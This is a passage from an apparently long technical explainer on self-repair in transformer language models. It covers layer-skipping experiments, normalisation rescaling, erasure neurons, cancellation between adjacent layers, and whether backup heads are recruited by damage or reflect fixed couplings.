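A cruder test is to skip or reorder a network's layers and see whether it still works. A "layer" here means an attention layer together with its MLP layer. Skipping one amounts to zero ablating both, so the residual stream passes to the next layer unchanged.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an early test of skipping individual layers. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other barely raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

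In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) skipped one layer at a time in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In a separate test, they swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, so that layer 8 ran before layer 7, for example. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token without retraining.

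That range can't include the first layer, because skipping or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and left predictions spread thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues think the first layer finishes turning tokens into vectors that the rest of the network can use, so without it every later layer receives unfamiliar input. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, though GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than skipping one.

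The milder effect of swaps suggests that the order of some neighbouring layers matters little. Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of layers twice, in models that included the newer Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Repeating layers in the second half of the network made predictions more confident. Repeating those about 80–90% of the way through also improved scores on standard tests, which suggests that not every layer needs exactly the input it received in training.

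These experiments don't establish self-repair, because they mainly measure the final prediction, which redundancy alone can leave unchanged. Lad and colleagues therefore offer both redundancy and self-repair as possible explanations.

Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, tried to separate the two in a different kind of model, the tabular foundation model. These transformers use table rows with known labels, such as patients with and without a disease, to predict the labels of new rows. The researchers tested six of these models on 49 classification tasks.

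In the tabular models, as in language models, skipping an early layer did the most damage, and skipping a middle or late one usually did little. But the tabular models were considerably more sensitive to swaps. The researchers suggest that some neighbouring layers may have specialised to work in a fixed order. A swap also disturbs two layers at once, so the model has more to recover from.

To find where the recovery happened, Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn the vectors at that point into a prediction. They could then skip one layer and track the prediction's accuracy through all later layers. If skipping a layer does not affect even the next layer's prediction, the skipped layer was redundant for the task. If the prediction gets worse and then improves, later layers have compensated for the missing one.

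Skipping a middle or late layer often caused accuracy to drop and then recover, most clearly in the model TabPFN v2. The damage from skipping the earliest layers generally persisted to the end. TabICL and LimiX-2M were less affected by losing an early layer, probably because they process the table more thoroughly before it reaches the first layer. This fits the explanation that the first layer of a language model matters so much because it prepares the input for all the others.

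The recovery is good evidence that later layers can do some of the skipped layer's work, but it isn't the same measurement as self-repair in a language model. The researchers tracked accuracy and did not compare each later layer's contribution with and without the skipped layer. Accuracy can recover without any layer changing what it contributes. If the intact model reaches its best accuracy by layer 8 and the damaged one only by layer 11, the two end up equal because the intact model stopped improving after layer 8. Part of the initial drop might also come from the decoders, which were trained on vectors from an undamaged network.

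Still, the layer experiments and the direct measurements both show that the network recovers best from damage to its middle layers. Many layers come after these, and they can still work with the altered residual stream. Damage at the very start corrupts the information that later layers would need to make a repair.

### Which models researchers have tested

Researchers have found compensation in language models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to models released in 2024, including some trained to follow instructions. Gupta and colleagues also found it in Llama 3.1 8B. Ahmad and colleagues measured compensating responses in instruction-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They asked these models whether statements were true or false, and disturbed one or two important neurons in each model.

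The largest model in any of these studies is Pythia 12B, which is small by current standards. Net repair declines with size across the Pythia family, so extrapolating to models many times larger is risky. It might keep shrinking, or it might level off, as it appears to do between 6.9 and 12 billion parameters.

Self-repair is also harder to measure in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. A small network called a router chooses the blocks based on the residual stream, so an ablation can change which blocks run as well as what they compute. OLMoE, a model of this type, became less accurate on the name task without its name movers. That drop in accuracy measures only the damage that remained, so it doesn't show how much the rest of the network compensated.

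## Which mechanisms make up the loss?

Self-repair can come from later attention heads, later MLP layers or the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda measured the contribution of normalisation as the repair not accounted for by the heads and MLP layers. It was large enough to matter, although they had expected it to be small because interpretability researchers often treat normalisation as a technicality.

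### Normalisation rescales what is left

Some last-layer heads in Pythia-1B show self-repair even though no attention head or MLP comes after them. The attention and MLP parts of each layer read the same input and work in parallel, so a last-layer head writes directly to the final residual stream, and only the final normalisation can compensate for the head's removal.

Normalisation divides the stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If removing a head shortens the stream, the factor falls to a smaller value, S′. The network then divides everything still in the stream by less, so all of it counts for more. For a head with no components after it, the result is:

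change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

This follows from the logit, which is w·r/S in the intact model if we leave out the constant b. Ablation adds a vector d to the stream, equal to the replacement minus the head's old output, so the logit becomes w·(r + d)/S′. This equals S/S′ times (w·r/S + w·d/S), where w·d/S is the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the original logit gives the formula.

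Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02.

- The existing logit grows by 0.02 × 10 = 0.20.
- The lost direct effect counts as 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51.
- The logit therefore falls by 0.31.

Without rescaling it would have fallen by 0.5, so self-repair is 0.19, or 38% of the loss, though no component responded.

The formula also explains some cases of overcorrection, in which removing a head raises the logit. Rescaling adds 2% of the remaining logit, however little the head contributed. If the head had contributed only 0.1, rescaling would have added about 0.2, so the logit would have risen.

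Rescaling multiplies every centred logit by the same number, so it never changes which token ranks first. At a ratio of 1.02, a token that was 10 logits ahead of another moves 0.2 further ahead. This restores some of the model's confidence in whichever answer ranks first without the head, but none of the information that the head supplied.

### Why removing a head shortens the stream

Rushing and Nanda suggest that removing a component's output usually shortens the residual stream because components tend to write in similar directions. A head with a large direct effect pushes towards the right token, and other components are probably pushing the same way, so the head's output points partly along the stream. A replacement output from an unrelated text is unlikely to point in the right direction to restore the lost length.

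Zero ablation exaggerates the shrinkage because it removes the head's output without replacing it. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 3, with a component of 1 along the stream. Setting the output to zero leaves a stream of length √(10² − 2 × 10 × 1 + 3²) = 9.43, so S/S′ is 1.06. Resample ablation replaces the output with another vector. If that vector also has length 3 and is at right angles to the remaining stream, the new length is √(89 + 9) = 9.90, and the ratio is only 1.01.

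Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. With another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head's direct effect had also been to raise it. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, however, all three methods changed the scaling factor by similar amounts.

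### Neurons that cancel less

Many late MLP layers in the Chinchilla model suppress the answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After an ablation, an MLP layer can make up for the loss by suppressing the answer less, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

Suppose an early component adds x to a token's logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Removing the early component may leave the later one with nothing to cancel. The logit then falls by only 0.3x, and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. The negative heads in GPT-2 Small behave this way on the name task.

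This works only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component causes both the addition and the subtraction, removing the earlier component leaves the subtraction in place, and the logit falls by the full x.

Rushing and Nanda removed head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the final MLP layer, to find out which parts of that layer do the erasing. They took the 2% of tokens on which the layer repaired the most and, for each one, identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron had typically been pushing against the right token, and it pushed less hard after the ablation. The layer as a whole still almost always pushed towards the right token, so its total effect alone would not have revealed the erasing neurons.

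A few neurons do much of the repair. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda removed head 30.8, the most helpful neuron compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they tested. They also observed informally, across several models, that the top few neurons together often accounted for nearly all of the layer's net repair.

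Roughly 40% of the layer's neurons also change a little, some helping and some hurting, and these changes mostly cancel out. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 most helpful of the 4,096 neurons accounted for only about half the total size of the changes, regardless of sign. Some of the helpful neurons are not erasers. In Llama-7B, only the most helpful one pushed against the right token on average before the ablation.

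The neurons that help also differ from one text to another. When head 10.11 was removed, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens, though the same neurons often recurred within a single prompt. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the helpful neurons may be suppression neurons, which each lower the probability of a particular group of related tokens. If so, different predictions would involve different neurons, and a list of erasing neurons compiled from one kind of text would be of little use for another.

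### Erasure between neighbouring layers

Undamaged models also contain cancellation that isn't limited to the answer's logit. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what the layers of various models write to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. A "layer" here again means an attention layer together with its MLP layer.

In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to partly cancel that of the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers was about −0.2, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. If both outputs have the same length, the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because for random vectors with 4,096 entries, as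 in Llama 3.1 8B, even a similarity of −0.1 would be about six standard deviations below the average.

A negative similarity alone could result from a common cause further upstream. Patrawala and colleagues therefore changed the strength of one layer's output and found that the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Weakening or removing a layer should then also weaken the next layer's correction, which would be anti-erasure on a larger scale.

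However, this can't be the general explanation for self-repair, because the pattern is absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, even though GPT-2 Small shows strong repair. The correction is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, whereas Rushing and Nanda found most repair of direct effects in later layers. And cosine similarity compares entire outputs, much of which may not affect the answer's logit.

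### Heads that contribute more

Attention heads can also add more to the answer than they did before the removal, which is what the name "Hydra effect" describes. The clearest case is in GPT-2 Small, where the combined contribution of the backup heads roughly triples once the name movers are removed. Unlike weakened erasure, this replaces part of the lost contribution with a contribution of the same kind.

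Dividing a repair between attention and MLP layers therefore doesn't quite separate these two mechanisms. When attention heads account for a repair, some may be copying the answer more while others are suppressing it less. Telling them apart requires knowing the sign of each head's contribution before the ablation and how that contribution changed.

In the Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues found that the response shifts from attention to MLP layers when the damage is deeper in the network, with MLP layers accounting for almost all of it when the damage is at layer 23 of 32. About a quarter of the attention layers come after layer 23, so the network has not run out of them.

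GPT-2 Small doesn't fit this pattern. Its name movers are in layers 9 and 10 of 12, about as far through the network as layer 23 is in the Chinchilla model. Yet when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, other attention heads supplied essentially all of the repair. The tasks may explain the difference. GPT-2 Small has to produce a name that is already in the prompt, and only attention can bring it to the last position. The prompt about Honus Wagner doesn't contain "baseball", so the word has to come from what the model has learned. The shift from attention to MLP layers was found in one model recalling facts, and it may not hold for other tasks.

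*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how compensation can also happen inside a single attention head. A head gets its attention weights by applying softmax to a score for each position. Suppose it puts half its weight on each of two positions that hold the same information, such as two mentions of "Mary". If an ablation wipes out the score for one mention, the softmax shifts that weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same unless the other score is wiped out too.

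Like the final normalisation, this is a fixed rule that scales up whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda's measure would usually not detect it, because an earlier head that only helps a later head find the first "Mary" has almost no direct effect on the answer.

### How much of the repair is only rescaling?

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over heads in many layers of several models. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5% in their experiments and consider it ruled out as an explanation there. Gong and colleagues found that holding normalisation fixed made backup heads easier to identify. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the three teams disturbed the models in different ways and measured different things.

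The 30% figure for normalisation is a share of the removed head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe it as a share of the self-repair, which would be a different quantity. If later changes restore 60% of a head's direct effect, including 30% from normalisation, then normalisation accounts for half of the repair. They also capped each token's percentage for this estimate, so they treat it as a sign that normalisation matters rather than as a precise figure.

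In their true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of the important neurons with values from a matching statement that had the opposite answer. Some later neurons that had contributed against the correct answer then contributed less against it, or even in its favor. To check whether rescaling could explain this, the team measured the length of the final stream on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models, then calculated how much rescaling alone would have changed the contribution of one responding neuron per model.

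Rescaling explained the largest share of the change for a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. On true statements, that neuron's contribution to the verdict went from −2.86 to +4.08 when the disturbance was four times as large as a plain swap. The stream had grown longer, so S/S′ was 0.89. Multiplying −2.86 by 0.89 raises it by 0.315, which is 4.5% of the total change of 6.94. With a plain swap, which keeps the disturbed neurons within their normal range of values, the share was at most 0.6% for all three neurons. In half of the cases the team examined, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling also can't explain why all three neurons switched from opposition to support at large enough disturbances, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a contribution's sign.

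One reason for the gap between 30% and 4.5% is that a swap inserts a vector that points against the existing signal, rather than deleting anything. A small inserted vector shortens the stream, but a large enough one lengthens it because the vector adds length of its own. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's, since deletion tends to shorten the stream, and that they would still control for normalisation in any deletion experiment.

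The other reason is that Rushing and Nanda measured the rescaling's effect on the answer's whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured its effect on one neuron's contribution. In the earlier example, a ratio of 1.02 added 0.20 to a logit of 10, which is 40% of the 0.5 that the removed head had contributed. If a neuron subtracts 0.5 from the logit, the same ratio would change its contribution by only 0.01. Normalisation could therefore restore much of the lost logit while explaining almost none of a neuron's response, even within the same forward pass.

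Gong and colleagues deleted the three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small. They then scored every other head by how much more ablating it changed the model's predictions with the name movers gone than with them intact. The score ranked a randomly chosen head from the eight known backups above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The team then repeated the test with normalisation held fixed. In every ablated run, they reused the scaling factors from the intact run, both at the final normalisation and at the ones before each layer. The success rate rose to 98.3%. The backups kept 81% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling had evidently inflated the apparent importance of heads in general, which made the backups stand out less.

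This shows that normalisation doesn't create the backup heads' response, though about a fifth of their measured growth depended on it. The result doesn't give normalisation's share of the repair, because the score measures how much a head matters rather than how much of the lost logit is restored. A rough calculation suggests that the final rescaling contributes little on this task. The margin was 2.29 after the name movers were removed, and later changes had restored 2.24 of it. Even if S/S′ had been as high as 1.1, undoing the final rescaling would have lowered the margin by only 0.21. The effect is small because rescaling changes a value in proportion to its size, and the margin between two plausible names is much smaller than the full logit of a confident prediction.

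Studies that report an answer's logit are therefore more exposed to this effect than those that report a margin, and zero ablation makes it worse. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation scale while ablating. With the scale frozen, any remaining repair must come from attention heads and MLP layers whose outputs have changed.

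## Does the damage switch anything on, or was the compensation already there?

When a later component's output changes after an ablation, the cause could be recruitment, in which a backup that was dormant in the intact model starts working because another component has failed. It could also be a fixed coupling, in which the later component always responded by a set amount per unit of the earlier component's output, and the ablation changed only that output.

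If the couplings are fixed, researchers could in principle find the compensating components, and predict the size of their effect, without damaging the model. If damage activates these components, researchers can find them only by removing parts of the model and observing what changes.

Ablation doesn't change the model's weights, so each remaining component still computes the same function of its input. Whether the damage switches anything on depends on the shape of that function. It might be flat near the normal input and jump once the input has changed enough, like a switch, or its output might change in proportion to any change in the input.

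### A toy model with and without a switch

McGrath and colleagues describe self-repair with a very small model. An early component receives a number u and normally outputs x = u. The final output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f is whatever the later components add. An ablation sets x to 0. Which functions f would leave y unchanged? One is erasure, f = −x, which makes y zero with or without the ablation. The other is their model of self-repair:

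f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Here y equals u in both cases. This function is a switch because it adds nothing in the intact model and adds the full amount as soon as x differs from u.

However, the real model they studied restored only about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, and a function with no switch can do that too:

f = 0.7(u − x)

The later component follows the same formula before and after the ablation, f = 0.7(u − x), where x is what the early component writes. It receives u by some other route, adds 0.7 of it, and subtracts 0.7 of x. In the intact model x equals u, so the two parts cancel and f is zero. After the ablation x is zero, so f is 0.7u and the output falls by 0.3u instead of u.

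Therefore, if a component adds nothing before the damage, that doesn't prove the damage recruited it. The table below sets u to 1 and compares the two functions with a made-up third one, which adds 0.7 when x is below 0.4 and nothing otherwise.

| Early output x | Original switch | Fixed coupling | Threshold at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 1 (intact) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.07 | 0 |
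| 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0 (ablated) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The fixed-coupling and threshold explanations predict the same results for the intact model and for complete removal, which are the only two conditions an ordinary ablation experiment measures. Telling them apart requires a partial change to the component.

McGrath and colleagues report approximately linear effects, but these don't establish that the coupling is fixed. Their line compares different prompts, with the layer fully ablated on every one. A fixed coupling and a threshold component that adds 0.7u once triggered would both produce this line, because both contributions are proportional to u. The paper leaves open what the compensating heads respond to.

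### Turning the ablation into a dose

Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the disturbance. Their true-or-false task paired each true statement with a false one that was identical except for one detail, such as the name of a city. They used only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which gave them between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

The team calls one or two neurons in each of the four models the core. When the team gave these neurons the activations they had on the partner statement, the model's margin for the right verdict fell by 53% to 57%.

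Suppose a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. The midpoint, m = (a + a′)/2, carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading. If an experimenter sets the neuron to some value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

At a dose of 1, the neuron has its normal value. At −1 it has its value from the partner statement, so it signals the opposite verdict, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. Zero, mean and resample ablation all set the neuron to some value on this scale.

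The team then measured how much a later neuron contributes at each dose. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where they had given the core a dose of the same size, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it. This is a total effect, so it includes whatever still later components do with the neuron's output. The result was roughly a straight line:

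E = own + γ × λ

E is the later neuron's contribution. The term "own" is what the neuron contributes when the core carries no signal, based on information that reaches it by other routes. The slope γ is how strongly the core's signal changes E. Ahmad and colleagues call a neuron with a negative slope a counterweight, because in the intact model it opposes the core's signal in proportion to that signal. They call a neuron with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the signal on.

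### A worked example

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and −2 on the false partner. The midpoint is 1, and a′ − a is −6. Zero ablation then gives a dose of

λ = 2(1 − 0)/(−6) = −1/3

Setting this neuron to zero overshoots the midpoint and leaves a weak signal for the wrong verdict, so zero is not a neutral value for it.

A later neuron with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes 1 − 2 = −1 in the intact model, so it counts against the right verdict. At a dose of −1/3 it contributes 1 + 2/3 ≈ 1.67. Nothing has switched on, because "own" and γ are the same in both cases. A researcher who saw only the two contributions might well conclude that the neuron had taken over from the core.

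The 1.67 figure applies to the team's paired procedure, which sets the core neuron to 0 on the true statement and to 2, the mirror image around the midpoint, on the false one. An ordinary zero ablation sets it to 0 on both. The later neuron then gets the same core signal on both statements, so that signal cancels in the comparison and the contribution is "own", or 1. The later neuron still goes from opposing the verdict to supporting it.

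As long as the linear relationship holds, giving the core the same value on every statement can cancel a counterweight's opposition but can't turn it into support. Any support that appears must come from the neuron's other sources of information.

This matters for the most dramatic results, such as the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that went from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. The disturbance there was four times as large as a plain swap. That is a dose of −7, which goes far beyond removal and sends a strong signal for the wrong verdict. Ahmad and colleagues feature one counterweight from each model, and the fitted lines suggest that all four would still oppose the right verdict at a dose of 0, where the core's signal is removed. They would oppose it less than before, which is anti-erasure, but would support it only once the signal was reversed.

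### How good is the line?

The team tested 81 directions that come after the core. Most are single neurons, and the rest are parts of the output of attention heads or MLP layers. For each direction, the team fitted a line to three doses (1, 0 and −1). The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 directions, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the cutoff.

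The test behind the figure of 68 checks whether a direction's contribution changes with the dose, but not whether that change is linear.

After fitting the lines, the team tested them by running the models at two new doses, ½ and −½. The lines missed the new measurements by a median of 9% of each direction's range, and explained between 65% of the variance (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama). A threshold shared by most prompts would make the contribution flat over part of the range and steep over another, so the lines' fit at the new doses is good evidence against one.

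It is weaker evidence that the response is exactly straight. The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve through the old points should do fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues found that joining up the neighbouring measurements predicted the new ones with about a quarter of the straight line's squared error. A parabola had about a sixth of the line's error, so the response does bend slightly.

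Each point on these lines is also an average over hundreds of statements. If a neuron had a sharp threshold at a different dose for each statement, the average could still rise smoothly, so the fits don't rule out switches for individual statements.

The weights, which exist before any ablation, provide separate evidence. Each neuron reads the residual stream through its own input weights. The team measured how closely the vector that the core writes lines up with these weights, compared with 2,000 randomly chosen readers in the same layer. Directions with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models, as one would expect if the coupling is built into the network.

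The alignment doesn't predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. It also tracks the direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope, which is part of that contribution. The team therefore claims only that the weights indicate how strong a coupling is.

### The name-copying circuit

The same team repeated the test on GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and listed the relevant heads. They took pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged and swapped the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between the two sentences by varying amounts, using 300 pairs for each amount. They left the third name mover, 10.0, unaltered so that it could respond to the change.

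Ten heads on their list come late enough for the swap to affect them. Seven of these had reliable slopes, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the negative head that suppresses copying, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The other six were 10.0 itself and five heads that Ahmad and colleagues count as backups, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. None of the heads that the swap could not affect had a reliable slope.

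Two more backups, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded. The tenth head, 11.10, is the other negative head, and its response was curved. It reads the output of 10.7, which was also changing. When the team swapped 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response became almost straight, and a linear fit explained 97% of the variance, up from 41%. The count of seven depends partly on the method, because all ten heads had reliable slopes under the comparison the team used for the true-or-false task.

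This strongly supports a fixed coupling in head 10.7, where copy suppression already suggested one. The case is weaker for the backup heads, whose behavior recruitment is supposed to explain. The slopes of the seven backups add up to about 0.32, so moving the name movers from their normal values to the neutral midpoint should raise the backups' combined contribution by about that much. Gong and colleagues found that it rose by 1.11 when they zeroed all three name movers. The mismatch is even clearer for head 10.6, whose direct contribution tripled in their experiment, although its slope here is too small to distinguish from zero.

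The two experiments disturbed different heads in different ways, and one measured total effects while the other measured direct effects, so both results can be right. But nobody has shown that the slopes account for all of the backups' growth.

### Limits of the dose account

Ahmad and colleagues developed their account on one kind of question and read the answer at one token. They chose the 81 directions in advance by their output weights, which raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". This avoids picking components after seeing how they respond, but it leaves out any compensating component whose output doesn't correspond to readable words. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may be quite different in the rest of the network.

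The repair was also modest. In the instruction-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the compensating directions restored between 6% and 11% of the margin lost to the disturbance. These directions could behave linearly while larger repairs elsewhere work differently.

Beyond a dose of −1 the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions still follow their lines. Ordinary ablations often produce doses outside the range where the responses follow a line. The dose is a ratio, so it becomes very large for a statement on which the core neuron barely distinguishes true from false. Mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in the true-or-false models. In GPT-2 Small, mean-ablating head 9.6 produced doses outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

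Differences in how much each replacement changes the signal might explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Suppose an experimenter resamples a core neuron from a balanced set of true and false statements. About half of the replacements come from statements with the same verdict and change very little, while the other half reverse the signal. The later components could respond consistently to the size of the change and still give scattered results. McGrath and colleagues saw large differences between replacements, though on a different task.

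None of this shows that recruitment never happens. Ahmad and colleagues say that their account would fail for a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. They call this "genuine gating" and don't claim to have ruled it out.

### Layers that cancel each other in undamaged models

A fixed coupling should also be visible in an undamaged model. Patrawala and colleagues found cancellation between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families, which is opposition of this sort on a much larger scale. Typical cosine similarities range from −0.15 to −0.3, and some reach −0.4. Layers further apart mostly write vectors that are unrelated or point in similar directions.

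The similarities between neighbouring layers fall into two groups, a large one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1. The cancellation is therefore a distinct pattern rather than the extreme end of random variation. MLP layers seem to do most of the cancelling, since their outputs tend to oppose those of both the previous MLP layer and the attention layer just before them. The outputs of attention layers tend to reinforce one another.

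The team tested whether a layer responds to its predecessor by multiplying the earlier layer's output by factors between 0 and 2. In every layer where the cancellation was present, the response was roughly proportional to the earlier layer's output, both for individual tokens and on average.

At a factor of 0, which removes the earlier layer's output, the similarity could become positive, meaning that the next layer wrote in the direction of the missing output. This effect was strongest in the early layers. Weaker cancellation can't explain it, because a layer that only cancels the earlier output would write nothing once that output is gone. The result fits a coupling like 0.7(u − x), in which the later component can also get the missing information by another route. But Patrawala and colleagues warn that such extreme changes put the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that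 a separate repair mechanism may be responsible.

The team also asked whether the next layer shrinks everything its predecessor wrote or only some of it. For this they used the layer's Jacobian, a matrix J that approximates how the layer's output changes when a small vector Δ is added to its input:

change in output ≈ JΔ

Averaging J with its transpose gives a set of directions in the residual stream, each with an eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is how much the layer writes back along that direction for each unit added to its input. With an eigenvalue of −1, the layer removes the whole unit, and with 0.5, the unit grows to 1.5.

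For 50 cases with cancellation and 50 without, the team examined the 50 directions in which the earlier layer had written most strongly. Without cancellation, the eigenvalues clustered around 0, so the next layer mostly left these directions unchanged. With cancellation, they formed two clusters, one near −1 and one near 0.5, so the next layer almost completely removed some of what the earlier layer had written and strengthened other parts.

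The directions with eigenvalues near −1 show how an ablation could appear to trigger a complete repair. If the earlier layer writes 2 units in such a direction, the next layer writes −2. Removing the earlier layer's contribution also removes the −2, so the stream ends up with the same value in that direction. However, the Jacobian is reliable only for small changes, and removing a layer is a large one.

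### A learned pattern without a confirmed purpose

This cancellation develops during training and is not simply built into the architecture. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven checkpoints (versions saved during training) of each of three OLMo models. OLMo 7B showed no consistent cancellation 5% of the way through pretraining. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, cancellation had appeared in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread to more layers. The other two models developed in the same way.

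The cancellation does not seem to be only a correction for components writing too much. Components might overshoot because normalisation removes information about the size of the residual stream before they read it. But the cancellation remains strong in Gemma 2, which normalises both what each component reads and what it writes, and in OLMo 2, which normalises what each component writes instead of what it reads. The next layer also strengthens some of what the previous layer wrote, which correcting an overshoot would not explain.

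Patrawala and colleagues suggest instead that one layer writes features for several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context. Their example is the "202" at the end of "1,808,202". One layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones after attending to the earlier digits.

Some of the team's observations fit the idea that the cancelled parts are rejected interpretations. In Llama 3.1 8B, corrections are more frequent on tokens whose meaning depends on their surroundings, such as numbers, dates and punctuation. A line break gets 12.4 corrections on average as it passes through the network, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Tokens later in a text also get more corrections, about one extra for every 1,000 preceding tokens. But the team did not test the idea directly, and no experiment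 has confirmed it.

The layer results make fixed couplings more plausible in general, because they show components opposing each other in proportion even when nothing has been removed. They don't show that this opposition produces the self-repair that others have measured, and the best-studied backup heads are in GPT-2, where the pattern is absent.

### The best case for recruitment

Gong and colleagues give the most careful argument for taking dormant backups seriously. They prove that a model can contain two components that look identical while the model is intact. Both have the same activation, the model's output is equally sensitive to each, and ablating either one alone has no effect. But once the primary components are removed, only one of the two becomes important. No method that scores components one at a time in the intact model could tell them apart.

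The proof establishes that backups can be undetectable in the intact model, which is a serious problem for finding them without ablating anything. It doesn't establish that they work like switches, because the fixed coupling 0.7(u − x) satisfies the same conditions. In the intact model, the coupling's output is zero and removing it changes nothing, just like a component that never does anything. Unlike such a component, it responds immediately to a small change in x.

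The real backups in GPT-2 Small are also partly active before any damage, and they respond to it gradually. Freezing them lowers the margin further, but that would also happen if the coupling were fixed.

One of the team's controls also counts against the idea that the model reacts to damage in general. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the team picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. They removed each set in turn and repeated their ranking of the remaining heads. The ranking put a known backup above another head only 40% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with about 94% when the team removed the name movers. The backups evidently respond to the loss of particular heads. A fixed coupling would produce this result, but so would a switch that only those heads control.

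### An experiment that could separate the two

The test is to change the earlier component slightly and see whether the later one responds. In the toy model, lowering x from 1 to 0.9 raises the fixed coupling's contribution by 0.07. Extending that slope to complete removal predicts an increase of 0.70, which is exactly what happens. The threshold function doesn't respond to the small change, so its slope predicts no compensation, but complete removal raises its contribution by 0.70.

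Researchers could do the same for each later component in a real model. They would measure its slope close to the normal state, use this to predict its response to a full ablation, and compare the prediction with the result. The part of the response that the slope predicts was already there. A large remainder that appears abruptly at some dose would be evidence of recruitment. The answer might well be a mixture of the two, or differ between components.

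The experiment should measure each prompt separately, because averaging across prompts could hide thresholds. It should test small increases in the earlier component's output as well as decreases, since the later components' response ought to reverse direction if the coupling is fixed. It should also freeze normalisation and select the later components by whether their contribution grows under ablation, regardless of which words their outputs favour.

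The existing experiments each cover part of this. Patrawala and colleagues both strengthened and weakened a layer and looked at individual tokens, but they didn't measure the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues measured that effect, but their smallest step already moved the core a quarter of the way to its value on the opposite statement. The backup heads of GPT-2 Small would be a good place to start, because the slopes measured so far seem to predict much less growth than removing the name movers produces.

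## Why would training produce compensation for damage that never occurs in use?

Language models don't lose attention heads in ordinary use. The Hydra effect therefore puzzled McGrath and colleagues, because protecting a model against such damage seemed to waste parameters.

Gradient descent, the procedure used to train a model, adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text. A component that acts only after a failure doesn't affect the loss if nothing fails, so gradient descent can't improve it. Either something does fail during training, or the compensation is a by-product of something that helps the intact model.

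### Dropout

Dropout is the obvious candidate explanation because it deliberately damages the network during training, setting random activations to zero at every step. GPT-2's developers used a dropout rate of 10%, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025).

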